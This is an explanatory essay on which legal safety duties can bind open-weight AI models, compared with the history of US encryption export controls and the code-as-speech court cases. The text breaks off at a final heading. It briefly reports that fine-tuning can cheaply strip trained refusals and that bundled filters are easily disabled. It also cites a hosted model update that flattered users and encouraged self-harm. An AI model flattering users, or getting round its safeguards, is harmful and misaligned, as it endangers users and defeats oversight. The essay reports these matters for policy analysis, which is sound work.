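# Which safety obligations can bind open-weight AI models: lessons from cryptography export controls

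## What does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, and the best of them now trail the most advanced private systems by a matter of months. Safety practice for advanced AI mostly relies on the developer being able to monitor how people use a model, cut off those who abuse it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Once other people hold copies, the developer can do none of this to those copies, even if the law requires it. The United States faced a similar difficulty decades ago, when it tried to control the export of encryption software. Both cases raise the question of which legal duties still work for something that anyone can copy.

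### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model is in effect one very large formula. Its architecture sets the order of the calculations, and its weights are the numbers used in them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and each time the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights contain what the model has learned, and together with the architecture they are enough to run it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fit on a hard drive from an electronics shop, though no ordinary laptop could run the model at a useful speed.

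Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on far fewer examples and usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It has everyday uses, such as teaching a hospital's model to write discharge letters in the house format. It can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews experiments that did this for a few hundred dollars of computing. Here, tampering means any change to published weights that removes safeguards or brings out dangerous abilities. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights. A modifier is someone who alters a published model and uses or republishes the result, and a host is a business that stores model files for download or runs models for customers.

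Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never see the weights. With an open-weight model they can download the weights, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term that many companies use loosely. The best-known definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires an account of the training data, among other things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied one. The stricter standard is attainable, since a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

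The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters less for safety law than the dispute over the terms suggests, because anyone can run and retrain a model with the weights alone. Withholding the training data mostly limits scrutiny, since nobody outside the company can check what the model learned from or rebuild it from scratch.

### The controls that stay on the server

The model is only one part of the software in a hosted service. The service also checks the user's account, often filters the prompt, may filter the model's answer, and keeps a log. Publishing the weights releases only the model. A developer can bundle its filters with the download, but anyone who has the model can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

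| Control over a hosted model | What becomes of it for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer receives no logs and may not know the copy exists |
| Identity checks, rate limits, account bans | No account stands between the user and the model |
| Safety updates | The developer can post a corrected version, which nobody has to install |
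| Withdrawal | The developer can close its own download page; existing copies go on working |
| Refusals trained into the model | They travel with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them |
| Marks identifying output as AI-made | Marks added on the server disappear; a modifier can strip those built into the weights |
| Terms of use | They survive as a licence that is hard to enforce |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives a possible example of the last row in the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

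Hosting gives a developer less control than the table might suggest. Users also get harmful answers from hosted models, and a company that logs every request may still know little about what its customers do with the results. A developer that publishes weights still controls its own service. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, also offers its models through an app and a paid interface, where it can filter content and ban users as any other host can. According to Toh and Jain, the developer loses control over the downloaded copy.

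A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over the copies others download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional" because a company can open a private model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, and further copies work as well as the original. If the developer deletes the official file, people can still get the model from anyone who saved it or posted it elsewhere, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, says a release cannot be rolled back wholesale.

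In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published four months later and that now draws over three million downloads a month. If the same flaw had appeared in that model, OpenAI could only have posted a better version and asked people to switch.

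Running or fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits who can exploit a release at first, but the developer can't recall the weights, and more people will be able to use them as hardware gets cheaper.

### What openness gives in return

A customer may want this permanence, because a business that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier who can change or retire it without asking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says one benefit of open weights is that no provider can alter or discontinue the model a customer builds on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists private use as a benefit, since an organisation can run the model on its own machines without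 sending data to anyone.

Publishing weights also helps researchers, because some work on how models represent knowledge and goals requires reading the weights directly, which a hosted service does not allow. Outsiders can also check a company's claims against the actual model. Competition from open models lowers prices, for attackers too. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85 on two of Anthropic's hosted models, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Open models also support uses that no large company would serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

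The argument about defence is harder to settle. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot has an interest in saying so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) have the opposite interest because they write for Anthropic, which sells hosted models. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, criticises Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards but grants that the model's abilities can help defenders. Neither company has shown that defenders gain more than attackers. Toh and Jain accept most of the benefits above and conclude that only the most capable models should be withheld from public download.

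### How far open models trail in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September, Hedlin (2026) named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Moonshot has since taken the overall lead with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1.

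*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by December 3.

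Official evaluators have studied hacking skill most closely. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations.

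Newer estimates stay close to this range. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from Kimi's training to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can meet that aim and still let anyone download capabilities that were at the frontier months earlier.

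These numbers deserve some caution. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that each benchmark suits models of a particular era, so relying on a single one over time is misleading. The estimates also disagree on whether open models lag more in hacking than in general ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four on cyber. A lag in months can also hide a large difference in skill when the best models have just improved sharply. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

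A gap of two to seven months at release seems a fair estimate. A legislator who blocks one open release therefore mostly delays the spread of that level of capability, unless the block also covers the next company to reach it, which may well be in Beijing.

### When a duty binds

A legislature can enact a duty that nobody is able to perform. To sort the workable duties from the rest, every later section applies the same yardstick. It is this reference's own and comes from no statute or court. A duty binds if it meets all four of these conditions:

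1. Someone identifiable, and within the law's reach, owes it.
2. That party can still perform it when it falls due.
3. The authorities or others can detect a breach.
4. Performing it lowers risk even though copies are already out.

A developer can fulfill a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, because it still has sole control of them at that point. Developers of frontier models are also few and well known. The weak point is jurisdiction, because an American or European statute applies to Moonshot or Z.ai only so far as they do business there. Outsiders can also test the model before its weights are published if the developer uses staged release, which means opening access in steps, for example to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, then as a download. Moonshot first offered both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro as hosted models and scheduled the release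 of their weights for eleven days later. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, although the hosting arrangements limited them to some of their tests.

Breaches of a testing requirement are easier to detect with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. A regulator can demand the test results, and once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the tests on the same model and expose a false report.

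The fourth condition is harder to judge because copies of rival models are already out, even though copies of the new one are not. It therefore depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A test lowers that risk if the result can change what the company publishes. Maier describes one such case, in which Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also argues that irreversibility makes each step before release matter more, which strengthens the case for testing. The duty to test therefore passes for developers the law can reach.

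A duty to switch off every copy of a published model that turns out to be dangerous fails the second condition, because the developer cannot reach files on strangers' computers and no penalty would change that. The duty meets the first and fourth conditions, since the developer is just as easy to identify and compliance would make the world safer. One working copy anywhere would prove a breach, but it would not distinguish a company that spent millions chasing copies from one that did nothing. A government that imposed this duty would in practice be forbidding publication, because a developer could be sure of complying only by never releasing the weights.

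## How did US export law treat published cryptography?

In the 1990s, the US government came close to forbidding the publication of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone in the United States who wanted to put a strong version online first needed an export licence, for years under the same rules as arms dealers. Like a duty to test an AI model before release, the licence requirement applied while the author still had sole control of the code.

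### Encryption as a munition

The government placed encryption on the US Munitions List, its catalogue of military goods, in 1954, when almost all its users were armies and diplomats. The market had barely changed by 1977, when Admiral Bobby Ray Inman took charge of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that drug dealers were the only early buyers other than governments.

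Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, anyone in the business of making or exporting listed goods had to register with the State Department and obtain a licence before exporting them. Breaking the rules was a crime. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) explains that the State Department's arms regulations (ITAR) also required a licence to export "technical data", meaning unclassified information about how to design, make or use a listed item. The regulations exempted data already available to the public through bookshops, subscriptions or libraries. This left researchers unsure whether to ask permission before publishing new results.

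Under US law, disclosing technical data to a foreigner could count as an export, even inside the United States. Officials also treated posting material publicly online as an export, because an internet server sends a copy to whoever requests one. The Commerce Department made this explicit for encryption software when it took over the controls in December 1996. Its rule required anyone who put such software online to take precautions against foreign downloads (Federal Register, 1996). An approved system would check that each requesting computer was in the United States, warn the user about the export rules and make the user confirm that they understood them, so a page open to everyone could not meet these terms.

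### The dispute over research papers

The first clash was over ideas, before there was much software to control. In 1976, Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that articles and talks on cryptography might break the arms regulations. The IEEE had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on information theory that included several cryptography papers. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

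Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish. He told him the university would defend him if necessary but couldn't go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's graduate students were due to present papers, and the lawyer advised against it because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Corrigan-Gibbs recounts that the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

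Other officials did use legal force. In 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret from everyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons, set no end date and offered no route of appeal. It withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

In May 1978, the Justice Department told President Carter's science adviser that the arms regulations were presumptively unconstitutional as applied to cryptographic research. They were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they spoke, and they were broad enough to cover almost any discussion that might disclose technical data to a foreigner. The department thought a licence requirement for cryptographic information might be constitutional if the State Department had precise standards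 for granting or refusing licences and the government went to court promptly to justify each refusal.

The State Department redrafted the regulations without attempting the second change. Reviewing the draft in 1981, the Justice Department distinguished between business deals and publication. It said the government could require a licence from an American company that contracted to help a foreign firm with arms technology, but generally not from a speaker with no foreign client merely because someone in the audience might take the information abroad. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) went further in a footnote about information that a government agency had already released. The office's lawyers doubted that the government could "recapture" such information and could not conceive of a constitutional way to restrict its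 export.

These opinions were advice from one department to another, and the State Department continued licensing. The opinions did weaken any threat to prosecute academics. Inman had wanted a law restricting cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival" in Congress, so he turned to voluntary review.

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel designed the system. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. The group had rejected compulsory review, partly because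 its members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein cautions that cryptography was unusual in ways that anyone applying the system to another science would have to take into account. The field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, few papers caused problems, and the reviewing agency had the technical skill to judge them. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while a journal was considering it. The arrangement lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

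The government had more leverage over researchers who wanted its money. In 1980, the NSA objected to National Science Foundation grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent the most widely used public-key system. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results to it before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university objected to the wording and negotiated a different version. A grant condition is easier to defend than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing, because the researcher has agreed to it. But it does not bind anyone who funds their own work.

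### PGP as a file and as a book

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away because he feared that Congress would restrict strong encryption. It made public-key encryption available to anyone with a computer and an e-mail account. According to The Independent, a friend copied it to the internet, and federal prosecutors in California began investigating Zimmermann in 1993.

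A program like PGP exists in two forms. Source code is the text that programmers write and read. Object code is the version that a computer runs, and anyone with the source code can produce it automatically with standard tools.

The State Department maintained that putting either form online required a licence. It explained why in a letter to Phil Karn, an engineer who later sued over its refusal to let him freely export a disk of encryption source code. The department told Karn that it controlled the disk for its ability to encrypt communications, not for any information on it. It argued that the Justice Department's opinions did not help him because they concerned technical data, not working software. This distinction is difficult to apply to source code, because a student can learn from it how encryption works and a computer can turn the same text into a working program.

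Zimmermann then published the source code as a printed book. MIT Press asked the State Department in January 1995 to confirm that the book fell outside the arms regulations, and published it that March without receiving clearance. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995) records that distributors sold it abroad anyway. The paper's author, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was trying to find out whether he could legally scan the pages and publish the recovered software on the internet.

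The criminal investigation concerned the 1991 posting, not the book. Prosecutors dropped it on January 11, 1996, without charging anyone or explaining why. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann had always maintained that he did not put the program on the internet. The prosecutor, William Keane, said the law had not changed. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in McCullagh's mailing-list post *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996).

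The case never reached a court, so no judge decided whether posting PGP was an export or, if it was, who had exported it. Zimmermann had written the program and handed out copies, and someone else had apparently uploaded it. The duty to get a licence was easy to meet before release, but afterwards it was hard to hold any one person responsible for breaching it. By 1993 a conviction could have deterred other programmers, but PGP could no longer be recalled.

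### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of jurisdiction over civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covered civilian and dual-use goods but generally exempted published software. That exemption would have freed PGP from export control after the transfer, but Executive Order 13026 and the Commerce rule that followed kept encryption software under control even when it was published.

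In the order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) adopted the argument that the State Department had used against Karn. He directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might also convey, and not to treat it as "technology", the regulations' term for know-how. Regulating software as a kind of device made requiring a licence for it look less like censorship, which mattered because the government was already defending its controls in court.

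Export law normally required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere, because a control achieves little if they can. Clinton's order also suspended those provisions for encryption. Clinton declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts were too secret to be disclosed publicly or reviewed by a court. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but did not have to. As a result, exporters could no longer use the law to make the government show that requiring a licence reduced any risk.

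The Commerce rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), took effect on December 30. It kept encryption software under export control "even when publicly available". Software that Commerce already regulated kept its exemption. Exporters of the newly transferred encryption needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless their product qualified for one of several exceptions.

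In one exception, the government tried to change the products themselves. For two years, companies could export software with 56-bit keys, a strength then common in commercial products, if they promised to develop "key recovery" for later versions, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to renew the permission. The licence requirement thus gave the government bargaining power over companies that wanted to sell abroad, but not over programmers who gave software away.

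The rule left printed books of source code outside the EAR but kept the same code under control on a diskette or CD. Officials foresaw that people could scan the books, and reserved the option of controlling machine-scannable print. Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., used the exemption for print the following year. Hoffman (2020) recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that the company's lawyers and managers decided to print the complete source code of a new version in a typeface made for scanning. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists bought the 12 volumes, some 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to turn them back into software. The control on electronic copies added printing, shipping and tedious scanning, but did not prevent lawful publication of the program in Europe.

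### The publication exclusion today

The Commerce Department abandoned most of these restrictions in 2000. The remaining restrictions on published software are in section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

Paragraph (a) contains the general exclusion. Unclassified software or technology counts as "published", and falls outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The paragraph gives examples:

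- subscriptions open to anyone who wants them
- libraries and other public collections
- unlimited distribution at a conference or exhibition that the public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including on a website open to the public
- manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and similar material sent to co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making them public if accepted

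The last example resolves much of the 1977 dispute. Under the EAR, researchers can now send an unclassified cryptography paper to a foreign reviewer before publication without an export licence.

Paragraph (b) makes an exception for encryption software on the Commerce Department's control list, so publishing such software is not always enough to free it from the regulations. Under *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that now runs the controls, public source code is free once its publisher has notified the government by e-mail. Object code is free if its source code is public and has met the same requirement. The bureau freed object code in a 2011 rule, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*, partly because anyone could download it once it was public. A further rule in March 2021 removed some reporting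 duties, and the e-mail now seems to be necessary only for code with non-standard cryptography, though the guidance still describes it as a general requirement. Zimmermann could therefore post PGP today, as source code or as a finished program, after at most one e-mail.

Paragraph (c), which Commerce added in 2020, keeps certain gun files under export control even when anyone can download them. It covers software and technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. It applies only if the file is on the internet in an electronic format and ready to insert into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. One format it names is G-code, a list of instructions that moves a cutting tool. The exception does not cover a drawing that a gunsmith would have to interpret, so such a drawing can still qualify as published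 under paragraph (a).

A file that remains under the EAR does not always need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that other provisions determine whether one is needed, and these may depend on the item, the destination or the user. The publisher of a controlled file must still check those provisions, which the publisher of an ordinary program can ignore.

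Publication ends control under the EAR because paragraph (a) provides for it, and officials have written exceptions for encryption and gun files. Both exceptions cover files that machines can use, although people also read encryption source code. Officials can add an exception quickly, as they did with the 1996 encryption rule, which took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because the government classed it as a military and foreign affairs matter. The constitutional protection of speech limits such exceptions more firmly. Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger invoked it against the encryption controls, and later litigants raised it over gun files.

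## What did the courts decide about code as speech?

Karn, Bernstein and Junger based their lawsuits on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The rulings were narrower than "code is speech", the slogan people often use to sum up the cases. No appeals court decision still in force struck down the encryption controls, and in February 2026 one appeals court made First Amendment protection for code harder to claim.

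### The tests a court applies

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. It does not cover building a car engine, for example. The government may still restrict a covered activity, and whether a court upholds the restriction depends largely on how much justification the court demands.

A content-based rule singles out speech because of what is said. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a rule, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. A content-neutral rule, such as a noise limit that applies to every concert, restricts speech only as a side effect of some other aim. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these rules. The version of that test that matters for software comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Under it, the government must have an important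 interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it may restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints such as the licence requirement for encryption. A licensing scheme for speech is most likely to survive a court challenge if it has clear standards and prompt review in court, the safeguards the Justice Department recommended in 1978.

The government can also burden speech by requiring it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for compelled disclosure. Strict scrutiny is the default. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts may apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial"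 statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not unduly burden the company. Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, so companies strongly contest which test applies.

A ruling's force depends on which court made it. A federal district court's decision binds no other court. A court of appeals binds the lower federal courts in its circuit, which usually covers several states. The Supreme Court could settle when the First Amendment covers computer code for the whole country, but it has not done so.

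### Three challenges to the encryption controls

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether the arms regulations applied to *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption methods. The department said they did not. A week later Karn asked about a disk holding the same source code, and the department classed it as a munition.

Karn argued that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, refused to consider that complaint. The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing which items officials put on the Munitions List, and Richey read that bar as covering their decision about Karn's disk. The act did not block Karn's constitutional claims, but Richey called them "meritless". He treated the code and the programmer's comments on the disk as speech, then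 found the control content-neutral and upheld it under the *O'Brien* test. In his view, the government was trying to stop foreigners from encrypting messages, and it did not matter that they could learn the same methods from the book.

Karn appealed. While the appeal was pending, the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. The 1996 decision therefore shows how one judge applied the test, but no appeals court endorsed it.

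Bernstein did better. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. State Department officials said he needed a licence for both. They did not decide that the paper was free to publish until after he sued in 1995. Froomkin (1996), a law professor who summarised the first ruling for a mailing list, quotes Judge Marilyn Patel as calling this "disquieting", because the department had apparently classed the paper as a defence article for nearly two years.

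In April 1996 Patel refused to dismiss the case. She found "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French, and held that source code was speech even if it was essentially functional. That December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint because their licensing procedure lacked adequate safeguards. Control of encryption had just passed to Commerce, so Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, and Patel struck those down too in August 1997. Commerce had controlled encryption software even when it was published, unlike the other software it regulated, and this counted against the government.

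In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, so requiring a licence before publication created a risk of censorship. It gave no opinion on object code, because nobody had shown the court how people used it to express anything. Judge Nelson dissented, regarding encryption source code as a tool for building a machine. Internet Library records that Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view that source code is often not expressive. Bright suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

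Later that year the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. The government then loosened its rules, and the court dropped the rehearing as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. Bernstein challenged the revised rules too, but in 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat". Lawyers and judges still cite the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, although it has had no legal force since the court withdrew it.

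Junger won the appellate ruling that survived. He taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, calling such source code "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians communicate through scores that most people cannot read. Under the ruling, the code's ability to run a computer matters only when a court decides whether the government has justified its rule.

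In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit told the district court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the encryption rules, which Commerce had by then amended, but did not decide whether they would pass. The decision binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It requires the government to justify restrictions on source code but does not establish a right to publish it.

None of the three cases produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption software. Judge Richey had allowed the requirement, while Judge Patel had rejected it. The cases also didn't settle whether object code counts as speech, though Patel had suggested in passing that it too was a language.

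### DVD software and the limits of protection

The next disputes concerned DeCSS, a program that unscrambles the films on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. The defendant had posted the program as both source code and object code.

In 2001, the Second Circuit, based in New York, accepted that programmers could communicate with one another in either source code or object code, and it gave both broad First Amendment coverage. But it held that the First Amendment never protects the instructions a program gives to a computer. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on DeCSS, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. That function did not become speech just because a person must take a few actions to start the program. A publisher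 can therefore lose to a law aimed at what a file does, even if the court agrees that the file is speech.

In California, an association that licensed DVD encryption sued Andrew Bunner for misusing a trade secret after he reposted DeCSS. In January 2000, a trial court ordered him to stop distributing the program. An appeals court reversed, treating the program as "pure speech" and the order as an invalid prior restraint. In 2003, the state's Supreme Court agreed that computer programs are speech but held that courts may still restrain their publication to protect a valid trade secret. It sent the case back to determine whether a trade secret had ever been involved.

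In 2004 the appeals court held that the order burdened more speech than necessary, because DeCSS had circulated so widely by the time of the lawsuit that the DVD encryption method was no longer secret. A ban on dangerous software would not depend on secrecy as trade secret law does, but a government trying to restrict weights already in circulation could face a similar objection, because it would have to explain what the restriction still achieves. Whether a duty lowers risk once copies are out can therefore affect its constitutionality as well as its usefulness.

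### Gun files and the Third Circuit's new test

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take down the files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol, on the theory that posting them online was an export. The company sued, and the Fifth Circuit sided with the department on national security grounds, according to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. The court was deciding only whether to suspend the order during the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes that the parties settled before any court definitively resolved the First Amendment issue.

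In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for state residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company now screens visitors to its website and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. Its challenge to the state moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years in a dispute over which should hear it.

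The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled on February 12, 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code. But whoever claims protection must show that the use the law restricts involves expressing or communicating ideas. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose or use, gets no coverage. A court must examine:

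- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's reply that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. She also pointed to earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book.

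The panel upheld the dismissal of the case on a thin record. Defense Distributed had listed its file formats without explaining what each file did or conveyed, and it had turned down the district court's offer to let it add details. The panel did not rule that gun files are functional. It also rejected the argument that New Jersey's law was too vague, since the law specified both the kind of file and what a printer could make from it. Legislatures would find it harder to define model weights so narrowly, because the same file can be used to draft hospital letters and to write malware.

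Opinions differ on how much protection remains. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, since another appeals court had confirmed that code can be speech. The company's lawyers saw a serious setback. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to overturn the ruling, arguing that it conflicts with *Junger*, where the court considered the code's function only after finding that the First Amendment covered it. Under the new test, a publisher may lose before the government has to justify its regulation. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the test and denied a publisher temporary protection because its filings contained too few facts.

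According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court then requested a response, and the state filed one on November 25. At the start of December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

### Are a model's weights speech?

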